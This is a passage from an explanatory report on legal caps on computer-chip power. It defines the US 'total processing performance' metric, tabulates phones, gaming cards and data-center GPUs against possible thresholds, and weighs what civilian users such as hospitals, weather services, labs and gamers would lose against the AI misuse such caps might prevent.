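# Restricting powerful computer chips: what civilian users would lose and how far it would protect against malicious AI use

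## What it means to limit the power of chips

A chip cap is a legal or technical limit on the power of the computer chips, or linked groups of chips, that people may make, sell, own or use. The United States has judged computer exports by performance since at least 1991, and in October 2022 it added limits aimed at the chips used to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some supporters want to hold back a rival's military, while others want to slow AI development everywhere or keep strong AI away from people who would misuse it. All of them face the difficulty that these chips also do a great deal of ordinary work.

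The RTX 4090 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American chip designer Nvidia sells for personal computers. A GPU does many simple calculations at once. In a game, those calculations set the color of each pixel, and in a chemistry program they give the forces between the atoms of a protein. The same card can run an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. That model may help someone with homework or help them break into a company's network. All of these tasks consist mostly of multiplication and addition, so a limit on how fast the card multiplies affects gamers and chemists as well as attackers.

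Data center chips also have overlapping uses. Nvidia markets its 2022 H100 chip for building and running chatbots and for comparing DNA and protein sequences. The company says the H100 compares sequences up to seven times as fast as its previous chip.

### What makes a chip powerful

The main measure of a chip's power is the number of operations it can do each second, usually given in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). This figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. 64-bit numbers suit physics simulations, where small errors build up. AI models can work with 16 or even 8 bits, and a chip can do many more calculations per second at these lower precisions.

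A chip can calculate only as fast as data reach it, so its memory and its links to other chips matter too. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, is 3.35 terabytes per second. It can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips over Nvidia's own connection, about seven times what the standard connection inside a computer allows.

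Regulators need one number out of all this. The American one is total processing performance (TPP), and its definition appears in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal of rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts.

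Nvidia's product page lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The rate halves without sparsity, according to an H100 datasheet (Nvidia, 2024), and the US rule counts only this lower rate. That leaves about 990 trillion operations per second, or 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so the calculation for the H100 is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840.

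| Precision | Listed rate (trillions per second) | Rate without sparsity | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 67 | 4,288 |
| 32-bit | 67 | 67 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit | 1,979 | 990 | 15,840 |
| 8-bit | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |

Halving the bits doubles the rate, so the two AI formats have the same TPP apart from rounding. The 64-bit arithmetic used in traditional science scores barely a quarter as much. In principle, a designer could bring a chip under a TPP limit by slowing its arithmetic on shorter numbers while leaving its 64-bit speed alone. That would spare some simulations, but not the growing part of science that uses AI.

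A buyer can get around a limit on TPP alone by collecting a larger number of weaker chips. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that US officials had this in mind when they added a second measure, performance density, in 2023. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's computing silicon, counting only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors and excluding memory stacks. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a performance density of 6 if that area is 400 square millimeters, and 2 if it is 1,200. A high density indicates a newer, more efficient chip, the kind that makes a large AI project affordable, so by also using density, regulators can lower the TPP limit without restricting every old and inefficient chip.

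Any cap on one part of performance gives designers a reason to improve the others, and neither formula includes memory or the links between chips. The original 2022 rule did limit the speed of those links, but the government dropped that criterion after Nvidia designed models for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets ceilings on both memory bandwidth and TPP for certain sales to China.

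### Training and inference

Which part matters most depends on the job. Training builds an AI model from data. A program repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and two trillion tokens of training text would therefore need 8.4 × 10²³ operations. One H100 running at its full 16-bit rate would take about 27 years, and sixteen would take about 20 months. Real projects would take longer because they never reach the full rate.

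Developers split the training of a frontier model among thousands of chips, which have to exchange partial results throughout. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as extremely communication-intensive. A chip that does arithmetic quickly but has poor connections to other chips is therefore much less useful for training these models.

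Inference, running the finished model, uses the hardware differently. A language model writes one token at a time, and in the simplest design the chip must read every parameter from memory for each token. At 16 bits, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. That is too much for one H100 but fits on a pair of H100 NVLs, a version with more memory that Nvidia offers for models of this size. Reading 140 gigabytes at the pair's combined 7.8 terabytes per second takes about 18 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. For a single user, memory bandwidth limits the speed and most of the arithmetic capacity sits idle. A company serving many customers can use more of that capacity by handling their requests together and reading the parameters once for all of them.

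A cap on links mainly restricts training, a cap on memory bandwidth mainly restricts inference, and a cap on TPP restricts both, though it restricts a lone user's inference less than one would expect from the raw numbers. A cap on links also restricts inference for the very largest models, which need several linked chips to run. These differences matter for malicious use because someone who downloads a finished model can skip training, the expensive stage, and needs only enough memory to hold the model and the patience to wait for its output.

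### Five kinds of restriction

The narrowest restriction is an export limit by destination. According to CSET, the US rules of October 2023 required a license to send an H100 to China, which officials would probably refuse. Sending an RTX 4090 to China required a faster, lighter license, and sending one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam required none. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a bill from Representative John Moolenaar would tie the limit to what China can already produce at scale and adjust it as Chinese chips improve. Buyers in the United States can still buy any chip they can afford, so the direct civilian loss falls on users in the restricted countries.

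A limit on large linked groups applies to domestic buyers as well. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version in which chips communicate at full speed within a preauthorized group and only very slowly with anything outside it. The owner of a few chips would notice no difference, but a large training run would become impractical. Another approach is to allow large groups but supervise them. A draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book that calls for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, sets the threshold for supervision at the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips (16 H100-equivalents). Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it, as would every supercomputer, including those that do no AI work.

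Limits built into a chip depend on hardware-enabled mechanisms, features that report or restrict how the chip is used. The mildest only check a chip's location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, backs a US bill called the Chip Security Act, saying it would require location checks without a remote off switch. An amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have officials consult industry, privacy experts and universities on how to develop such mechanisms. Sastry and colleagues outline a stronger design, in which the chip carries a digital license that a regulator must renew periodically. If the license expires, the chip slows down or stops. They warn that an attacker who gained control of such a mechanism could shut down computers that people rely on, and they would reserve it for cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

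If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* proposes making it illegal for a person to hold more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few households. But its reach depends on the unit used to set the limit. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, falls under US export rules only because its TPP is at least 4,800, which is at least three-tenths of an H100's. An ownership limit written in total TPP, with no exemption for consumer cards, would affect a small animation studio or a university computer room even if it had far fewer than eight H100s.

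Production limits are the broadest because they affect every later buyer, whatever the purpose. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls for a complete halt to making and selling new data-center AI chips. It argues that data centers are easy to hide, unlike chip factories. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* would instead ban faster versions of processors that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. It argues that the ban would have a modest effect on other industries. However, gaming GPUs are also SIMD processors, so the ban would stop them from getting faster unless it exempted them.

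This order runs from the legally narrowest restriction to the broadest, but the effects on ordinary people can follow a quite different order. A location check inside every consumer graphics card would affect far more households than a production ban limited to data-center chips.

### Freezing and rolling back

A cap can hold chip power at its current level or lower it, and proposals for a "freeze" differ in what they would freeze. Some would freeze the speed of the best single chip. Factories could still make more chips of the permitted speed, so total computing power would keep growing. Feith (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, cited an estimate that American production in 2026 would equal 6.89 million B300s, a much newer Nvidia chip than the H100. Halting production would also stop the total stock from growing, and it would slowly shrink as chips wore out.

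"Today's level" also depends on the country. Feith told the senators that Huawei's newest chip, made in China, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. A worldwide ceiling at the level of the H100 would therefore be a rollback for American buyers but leave Chinese manufacturers room to improve.

Civilians would lose different things at different times under the two policies. A freeze would let users keep what they already have but deny them later improvements, and that loss would grow every year. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post from July 2026, puts the fall in the price of computing power at about 30% a year. If prices would otherwise have kept falling at that rate and a freeze stopped the fall completely, after five years users would be paying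 about six times what they would have paid without the freeze. That is an upper bound, since manufacturers could still find cheaper ways to make chips of the permitted speed.

A rollback does immediate harm because it removes machines already in use. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes one that would close the most advanced chip factories and have governments buy back existing AI chips. It argues that consumers would lose little except AI if the world reversed ten years of progress in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have barely improved in that time. The essay gives no figures for this and considers only consumers, although hospitals, weather services and laboratories have bought a good deal of data-center hardware in those ten years.

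### Civilian loss and harm prevented

A decision about any of these restrictions has to weigh civilian losses against the harm prevented. Those losses include more expensive or slower machines, as well as the risks that Sastry and colleagues list: threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power in whoever controls access to computing. The Astral Codex Ten post separates the direct effects of chip rules from the indirect effects of enforcing them. It defends a plan to register and inspect chip factories and data centers. Its guess is that the plan would raise prices by a few percent, and it predicts little indirect harm. Critics of the plan worry mostly about the indirect effects, so an estimate of chip prices will not settle the disagreement.

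How much civilian users would lose also depends on how specialized the restricted chips are. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that controls on the most advanced AI chips would have few side effects, since an H100 costs around $30,000 and needs a data center's power and cooling. This is a good argument about households, but a much weaker one about a genomics laboratory that rents time on an H100.

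The benefit of a cap is only the harm it would prevent. If an attacker can do the same damage with an older chip, a rented one or a smaller model, the cap has prevented nothing, however severe the attack.

Different evidence bears on what users would lose and on how much harm a limit would prevent. For the losses, counts of hardware in use show who depends on powerful chips, economic estimates put a value on that dependence, and past shortages and export bans show what users did when supply fell. For harm prevented, the most direct evidence is the record of how people have misused AI and on what hardware, together with engineering experiments on whether a chip can block one use and permit another. Histories of earlier regulation inform both questions, and surveys show which losses people say they would accept. The evidence is weakest for catastrophes that have never happened, where the case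 for a cap rests on formal argument and assumed probabilities.

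## Which everyday systems depend on powerful chips

Most household electronics use chips far too slow to come under any existing export limit. The main exceptions are machines for games, graphics and AI, along with the latest car computers and server processors. The table below gives the total processing performance (TPP) of some typical devices and shows which of three possible caps would cover each one. A cap covers any chip whose TPP reaches it, as in the American export rules. Those rules cover chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also have a high performance density. The H100 has a TPP of 15,840.

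Nvidia lists the RTX 5090 gaming card's peak rate as 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 838 × 8 = 6,704. The other figures use the same calculation with the makers' published rates.

| Device | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Caps that catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone: iPhone 16 Pro (2024) | about 280 | 8 | 60 | none |
| Laptop: Snapdragon X Elite (2024) | about 360 | up to 64 | 135 | none |
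| Console: PlayStation 5 (2020) | about 330 | 16 | 448 | none |
| Console: PlayStation 5 Pro (2024) | about 2,400 | 16 | 576 | 1,600 |
| Gaming card: RTX 3080 (2020) | 1,905 | 10 | 760 | 1,600 |
| Gaming card: RTX 5060 (2025) | 1,228 | 8 | 448 | none |
| Gaming card: RTX 5080 (2025) | 3,602 | 16 | 960 | 1,600 |
| Gaming card: RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 | 1,600 and 4,800 |
| Gaming card: RTX 5090 (2025) | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 | 1,600 and 4,800 |
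| Workstation card: RTX PRO 6000 (2025) | about 8,000 | 96 | 1,792 | 1,600 and 4,800 |
| Car computer: Tesla, per chip (2019) | about 590 | 8 | 68 | none |
| Car computer: Nvidia Drive Thor (2025) | about 4,000 | 64 | 273 | 1,600 |
| Server processor: Intel Xeon 6980P (2024) | 4,200 to 6,700 | up to 3,000 | 614 to 845 | 1,600, and 4,800 at higher clock speeds |
| Data-center AI chip: H100 (2022) | 15,840 | 80 | 3,350 | all three |
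| Data-center AI chip: Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 60,000 | 288 | 8,000 | all three |

Some rows are approximate. Apple and other phone makers often don't state the precision behind their figures, so the table assumes 8 bits. It also includes only the fastest part of a phone or laptop chip. The Xeon's figure is a range because its clock speed varies. Each of its 128 cores can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, enough that a general-purpose processor can come under export rules meant for AI. The Blackwell Ultra figure is based on Nvidia (2025), which lists 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

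A cap at 15,840 would not affect any consumer device in the table. At 4,800, it would cover the best gaming and workstation cards. At 1,600, it would also cover a games console and a six-year-old gaming card, but not a cheaper new card like the RTX 5060.

Removing the parts that speed up AI would not bring all of these products under the lowest cap. Without using its AI cores, the RTX 5090 does 104.8 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 3,354 (104.8 × 32). The same calculation gives 1,802 for the RTX 5080. To get these two cards under the cap, Nvidia would also have to slow the arithmetic they use to draw graphics.

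Performance density doesn't separate gaming chips from AI chips any better than total processing performance (TPP) does. The H100, an AI chip, has about 2.2 times the performance density of the RTX 5090, a gaming chip (about 19.5 versus 8.9), and 2.4 times its TPP.

### Uses that need an answer on the spot

A car's computer has a fraction of a second to recognize a pedestrian and brake, so it can't wait for a distant data center. Basic driver assistance needs very little computing. Mobileye, a large supplier of these systems, rates its EyeQ6 Lite chip at 5 trillion operations per second, which is a TPP of about 40 at 8 bits. Carmakers that want a car to handle more of the driving buy much faster computers, such as the Drive Thor in the table. A TPP cap of 1,600 would therefore not affect emergency braking but would hold back systems that do more of the driving. The effect on safety would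 depend on whether those systems turn out to prevent more crashes than the simpler ones.

Telephone networks work to even tighter deadlines. A 5G base station typically has about half a millisecond to process each slice of radio signal. Equipment makers mostly use processors designed for that one job, so a cap aimed at AI chips would hardly affect these networks today. That may change. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in the network supplier Nokia, partly to move radio processing onto Nvidia's chips.

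Payments depend heavily on chips being available and reliable, but very little on chip speed. Banks check card payments for fraud while the customer waits. IBM built the AI unit in its 2022 mainframe processor with this job in mind, and the unit does about 6 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 100. Fraud models are small compared with chatbots, and a bank can train them overnight on modest hardware.

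Medical imaging varies more in how much it depends on powerful chips. A CT scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and a computer beside it reconstructs the image from them, often with a workstation-class GPU. Simple methods ran on much older hardware, but newer ones need more computing because they use neural networks to remove noise. This can let the hospital give a lower dose of radiation. With a slower chip the scanner would still produce an image, but the hospital might have to choose between a longer wait and a noisier picture. The wait matters a great deal when a patient is having a stroke, though little for a routine scan. Ordinary X-ray and most ultrasound machines can run on chips well below 1,600.

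Games also have a deadline, though missing it harms nobody. A game running at 60 frames per second has under 17 milliseconds to draw each frame. Recent games increasingly meet that deadline by drawing a small picture and having a neural network enlarge it, or by drawing one frame and having the network generate up to three more. Nvidia reports that neural networks cut the memory for a scene's surface materials from 1,110 to 333 megabytes in a demonstration, and it predicts that all games will use AI for rendering. In a separate paper on workstation cards, it predicts the same for all 3D graphics. Nvidia sells the hardware and so has an interest in that forecast, but many games already use enough AI that a rule slowing only AI arithmetic would make them look worse or run less smoothly.

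Weather forecasters have hours to compute a forecast, but it is useless if it arrives late. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its main physics-based forecast on about a million cores of ordinary server processors. Each processor has a TPP of about 150, so a cap on single chips within the table's range would not affect them. A limit on linked groups of chips could affect them if it counted ordinary server processors.

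The forecast divides the globe into cells about 9 kilometers across. Halving the cell width requires four times as many cells and twice as many time steps, or about eight times the arithmetic. A machine with half the speed could therefore still meet the deadline with cells about 11 kilometers across, if the number of vertical layers stayed the same. Forecasts would become somewhat coarser, especially for small, violent storms.

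Since 2025 the same center has also issued forecasts from an AI model, which needs only minutes on a single data-center GPU. The model learned from decades of past weather reconstructed by physics-based models. In a computing shortage, forecasters would still need the big machine to produce new training data and to check the AI's results.

### Work that can wait

Researchers and engineers mostly use fast chips to get more done in a week. With slower chips, they would wait longer or try fewer ideas.

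Whether protein research needs the most powerful chips depends on the task. Programs that simulate the movement of a protein's atoms do mostly 32-bit arithmetic, which gaming cards do well for their price. An RTX 5090 can perform 104.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for an H100. Many academic laboratories therefore run these simulations on gaming cards, and a cap at 4,800 would deny them the best of those cards even though the work isn't AI.

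Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the AI system for predicting protein shapes that led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, in about eleven days on 64 of Google's own AI chips. Each chip had a TPP of a little under 2,000, so together they matched about eight H100s. A cap of 1,600 per chip would have ruled them out, but a cap of 4,800, or a limit of 16 H100-equivalents per group, would have allowed the project. The later AlphaFold 3 officially supports two models of data-center chip, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a TPP above 4,800. Scientists can run it on cards with less memory, but only for smaller groups of molecules.

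Engineers who simulate car crashes or the flow of air over a wing often need calculations with 64-bit numbers. Gaming cards are slow at these. An RTX 5090 performs under 2 trillion per second, compared with 67 trillion for an H100. That makes the H100 useful for this work, but large groups of ordinary server processors also do much of it. A company testing thousands of designs would immediately notice if its chips were a quarter slower, though an engineer who leaves a simulation running overnight might not.

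The newest AI chips are not always better at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia devoted most of the Blackwell Ultra's silicon to arithmetic on shorter numbers, and the chip performs little more than 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Engineers who rely on 64-bit arithmetic would lose little if it became unavailable, although its TPP is almost four times the H100's.

Film studios can wait longest for results. A single frame of an animated film may take many hours to render, and studios spread the frames over thousands of server processors. Slower chips would make a film more expensive or delay it. But artists want to see lighting changes immediately as they work, so they buy the workstation cards that a cap at 4,800 would cover.

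### Dependence through the cloud

People can use powerful chips without owning a device that contains one. Someone with a ten-year-old phone relies on data-center AI chips when asking a chatbot a question or scrolling through a social media feed. The phone only sends the request and shows the result.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, gives a rough idea of who uses this remote hardware. It estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. It tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the computing power in operation, with OpenAI alone using about 10% to 15%.

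The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers and older commercial uses. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers and companies using Google's own models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI computing went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI also lists biology, robotics and video generation among the likely uses, but has no breakdown of their shares.

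A cap on all data-center AI chips would affect a lot of computing unrelated to the most advanced models. Some of that computing is less valuable to the public than the rest. Many people would accept a less effective advertising system, for example. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to expand faster than the industry as a whole in 2026, so frontier developers' share of AI computing is probably higher now.

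Cloud companies can cope with slower chips more easily than a carmaker can, because they can install more of them. Four H100s roughly match one Blackwell Ultra in total processing performance (TPP). But the extra chips take up space and use more electricity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. A company forced back to the older chip would need about three times the power for the same work, when power is already hard to get. Users would face higher prices, slower replies or tighter limits on free services.

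### How few chips are AI chips

Supporters of regulation point out that AI chips are a tiny part of the industry's output. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and infer that rules for these chips could have minimal effects outside AI.

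The estimate is about the right size. The world makes roughly a trillion chips a year, so 0.00025% would be 2.5 million. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly has 98% of the AI GPU market* cites the analysis firm TechInsights' count of 3.76 million Nvidia data-center GPUs shipped in 2023. That would be nearly 0.0004% of all chips, but the count includes models that weren't high-end.

The share has risen since. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that manufacturers will produce about 20 million AI chips in 2026, compared with sales of 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds in 2025. Deloitte gives the share as 0.2%, but its own figures work out to about 0.002%, roughly eight times the 2023 estimate. Its estimate for 2026 alone is about as large as Epoch AI's count of all the AI chips the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

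These counts depend on what qualifies as an AI chip. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia leave out gaming GPUs and chips for self-driving cars, whose users are among the most likely to object to a broadly written cap.

A chip type's share of units is also a bad measure of how much depends on it. Deloitte calculates that the average chip sold in 2025 cost 74 cents, because most chips do small jobs such as regulating voltage or reading a sensor. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Deloitte expected them to bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026. Even in AI data centers, they are a small minority of the chips. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, reports that one AI server rack holds more than 4,500 packaged chips. If that rack has 72 GPUs, as Nvidia's large Blackwell Ultra system does, GPUs make up under 2% of its chips, even though it could not do its job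 without them.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of how much a product depends on a chip, because a cheap part can hold up an expensive product when it has no substitute. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that during the pandemic shortage, carmakers could not finish cars worth tens of thousands of dollars because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars.

Shares of factory capacity are a better guide to the side effects of a production limit. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's output of advanced logic chips in 2025, but over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Closing the most advanced chip factories, as one rollback proposal suggests, would therefore mostly affect phones, computers and other products, while limiting packaging would mostly affect AI. Limiting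 packaging might help some consumers, because the companies that make memory for AI chips also supply phones, cars and consoles, and AI demand pushed up prices for all of them in 2025.

None of these counts measures how easily people could switch to something else. Both versions of the PlayStation 5 play largely the same games, so the owner of a banned Pro would lose some picture quality but could still play on the standard model. For a laboratory with an RTX 4090 or an H100, a slower card might only mean a longer wait, or it might end a project because the model no longer fit in memory. How much users can do with slower chips also depends on software. Switzerland's weather service spent years rewriting its programs before it moved its forecasts to GPUs in 2016, when those chips had TPPs far below 1,600. Users who had to give up fast chips would presumably put similar effort into doing more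 with slow ones. Finding out how far they would get requires evidence about prices and past shortages.

### How far apart are consumer and data-center chips?

Many proposals assume a wide gap between the chips in AI data centers and those in people's homes. The appendix on shutting down AI development in *If Anyone Builds It* describes AI chips as typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers, meaning those that use a consumer CPU (the general-purpose processor in every PC).

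Critics replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a rule on AI chips would reach consumer GPUs long before it reached CPUs. One of the appendix's writers granted that an H100 is probably less than ten times as powerful as a top consumer GPU, but still defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it shows how burdensome a treaty would be. The writer considered a ban on the best gaming cards tolerable, but thought a ban on laptops would be very burdensome or impossible.

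Both claims fit the device table. An H100 has about 44 times the TPP of the laptop chip and 2.4 times that of an RTX 5090, a gaming card. It has 2.5 times the RTX 5090's memory and less than twice its bandwidth. Nvidia describes its gaming and data-center Blackwell chips as having the same architecture. The laptop comparison is the useful one for protecting households in general, but anyone writing a legal definition has to account for the RTX 5090.

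The gap between data-center chips and gaming cards also depends on the year. The Blackwell Ultra has about nine times the total processing performance (TPP) and memory of the RTX 5090, which came out in the same year. The gap in memory bandwidth has grown more slowly, from about 3.3 times the best gaming card of the time with the H100 to about 4.5 times with the Blackwell family. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives bandwidths of 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100 and up to 8 for the Blackwell family.

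Raw speed understates the advantage of data-center chips over consumer GPUs in training large models, because consumer GPUs lack the fast links that join data-center chips. The AI policy think tank IAPS tried to account for this in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, for which it reviewed technical work and interviewed experts in distributed computing. It estimates that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035. The best consumer GPUs partly make up for this because they cost less than a tenth as much and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar.

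IAPS concludes that a determined Chinese buyer could gather hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or even millions, over ten years. That would be enough to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not to keep up with the most advanced models. Practical obstacles include the shape of the cards and Nvidia's license terms, which forbid using many of them in data centers, but IAPS thinks a serious engineering effort could deal with these obstacles. News reports already describe Chinese workshops rebuilding gaming cards with more memory for AI work, and O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who linked large numbers of gaming GPUs for training in breach of Nvidia's terms.

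An Astral Codex Ten post argues that consumer hardware is less worrying, because delays and memory limits make many small chips much less useful than their total speed suggests. The largest successful training run spread over different places had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used data-center chips. Plan A, the proposal the post defends, estimates that training a single frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. If consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its present total, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan's options would include tradable production limits or a redesign of consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI.

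This argument is convincing for phones scattered around the world, but weaker for a warehouse full of RTX 5090s, which a single owner can connect with ordinary network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the pooling of gaming GPUs as a possible future problem and notes that cryptocurrency miners have already pooled hardware in a similar way. It says whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large attempt. If they couldn't, inspectors would have to examine privately owned computers, which would seriously intrude on privacy.

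The gap narrows again when a single user runs a trained model, because speed then depends mostly on memory bandwidth. An RTX 5090 can produce text at a little over half the speed of an H100, provided the model fits in the 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory.

It is hard to set a threshold for restricting chips that leaves consumers out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same 8-bit computing power as 33 H100s, which are data-center AI chips. To police groups of a few dozen H100s, inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling a hundred gaming GPUs.

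A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets its threshold in that range, at 16 H100-equivalents, the same as the draft on If Anyone Builds It. It also covers any group of AI chips with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Thirty-eight RTX 5090s would exceed the computing limit. Workstation cards reach the memory limit first. Fourteen RTX PRO 6000s would exceed it with only about seven H100s' worth of TPP, and a visual effects studio could easily own that many.

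It is unclear whether those cards would count. The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, which seems to exclude gaming cards, but it then includes GPUs and says the term may cover other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. *Article II* of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It has the same wording, and both drafts leave the details to an annex. On the widest reading, even desktop computers could count. Apple sold a 2025 Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory shared between its processor and graphics unit, and three of those would exceed the memory limit.

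The simplest way to protect consumers is to exempt their hardware by name. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) favors this even though it considers the best gaming GPUs "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than data-center ones. It argues that the world has too few gaming cards for a large secret stockpile, that a single buyer who bought a large share would attract attention, and that governments could not realistically recall the cards people already own. It accepts that malicious users could still get small amounts of computing power from gaming cards, enough to run models or adapt them to new purposes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement methods, excludes consumer GPUs and CPUs from its analysis and leaves to future research whether they could be used to break an agreement.

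## Economic estimates of what more computing power is worth

Laboratories, weather services and cloud customers would have to manage with slower machines even if a cap exempted consumer hardware. Valuing their loss requires measuring how much their results improve with more computing power. Economists have mostly measured firms' spending on computers, which hides most of the change because a dollar buys far more computing each year. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) counted computing operations instead.

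### Results in five fields

Researchers used decades of records from five fields to compare computing power with performance. They measured weather prediction by the error in temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, and oil exploration by the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded. For protein folding, they used a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matched the real one. For chess and Go programs, they used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead can expect about three-quarters of the points in a match.

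For each field they fitted the equation

result = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The logarithm rises by 1 whenever computing power rises tenfold, so b is the gain from a tenfold increase.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
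| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |

The equation means that each equal improvement requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. If a tenfold increase cuts the forecast error by a third of a degree, cutting it by another third takes another tenfold increase, or a hundredfold increase in total. The same thing happens in chess because each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must consider. If each player has ten possible moves, the program must consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. NOAA's three-day forecast error fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, and over roughly the same period its computing power grew by about half every year. Falling chip prices made much of this growth affordable.

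The shares in the last column reflect more than the effect of computing power. NOAA's computing power rose so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98% of its variation, so anything else that improved year by year, such as satellites or atmospheric theory, would match the forecasts almost as closely. In chess, the equation attributes only 12% of the improvement to everything except computing power. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program on a 1994 home computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat. Chess software had clearly improved a great deal too, and the equation attributes most of that improvement to hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their shares include the effect of new algorithms people needed to make use of faster machines.

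Their evidence that computing power causes the improvement comes from engineers. Before NOAA asks for a bigger computer, it tests what that computer would achieve, for example by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Oil companies and weather agencies have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which suggests they expect to benefit from them. This is good evidence that more computing helps, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

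The oil and protein results are the least secure. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding reported enough to estimate the computing power used. The oil estimate relies on BP alone, because the data from ExxonMobil and Total were too sparse and Chevron's looked unreliable. The trend in BP's data cannot continue for long, since two tenfold increases in computing power would add 86 percentage points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%.

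These records come from decades in which computing grew quickly and everyone planned for more of it, and none of them includes a ban. Users who lose a machine they already rely on may lose more than the slope predicts, because their software and staff are set up for it. The loss may be smaller for users who know about a limit in advance.

### When single processors stopped getting faster

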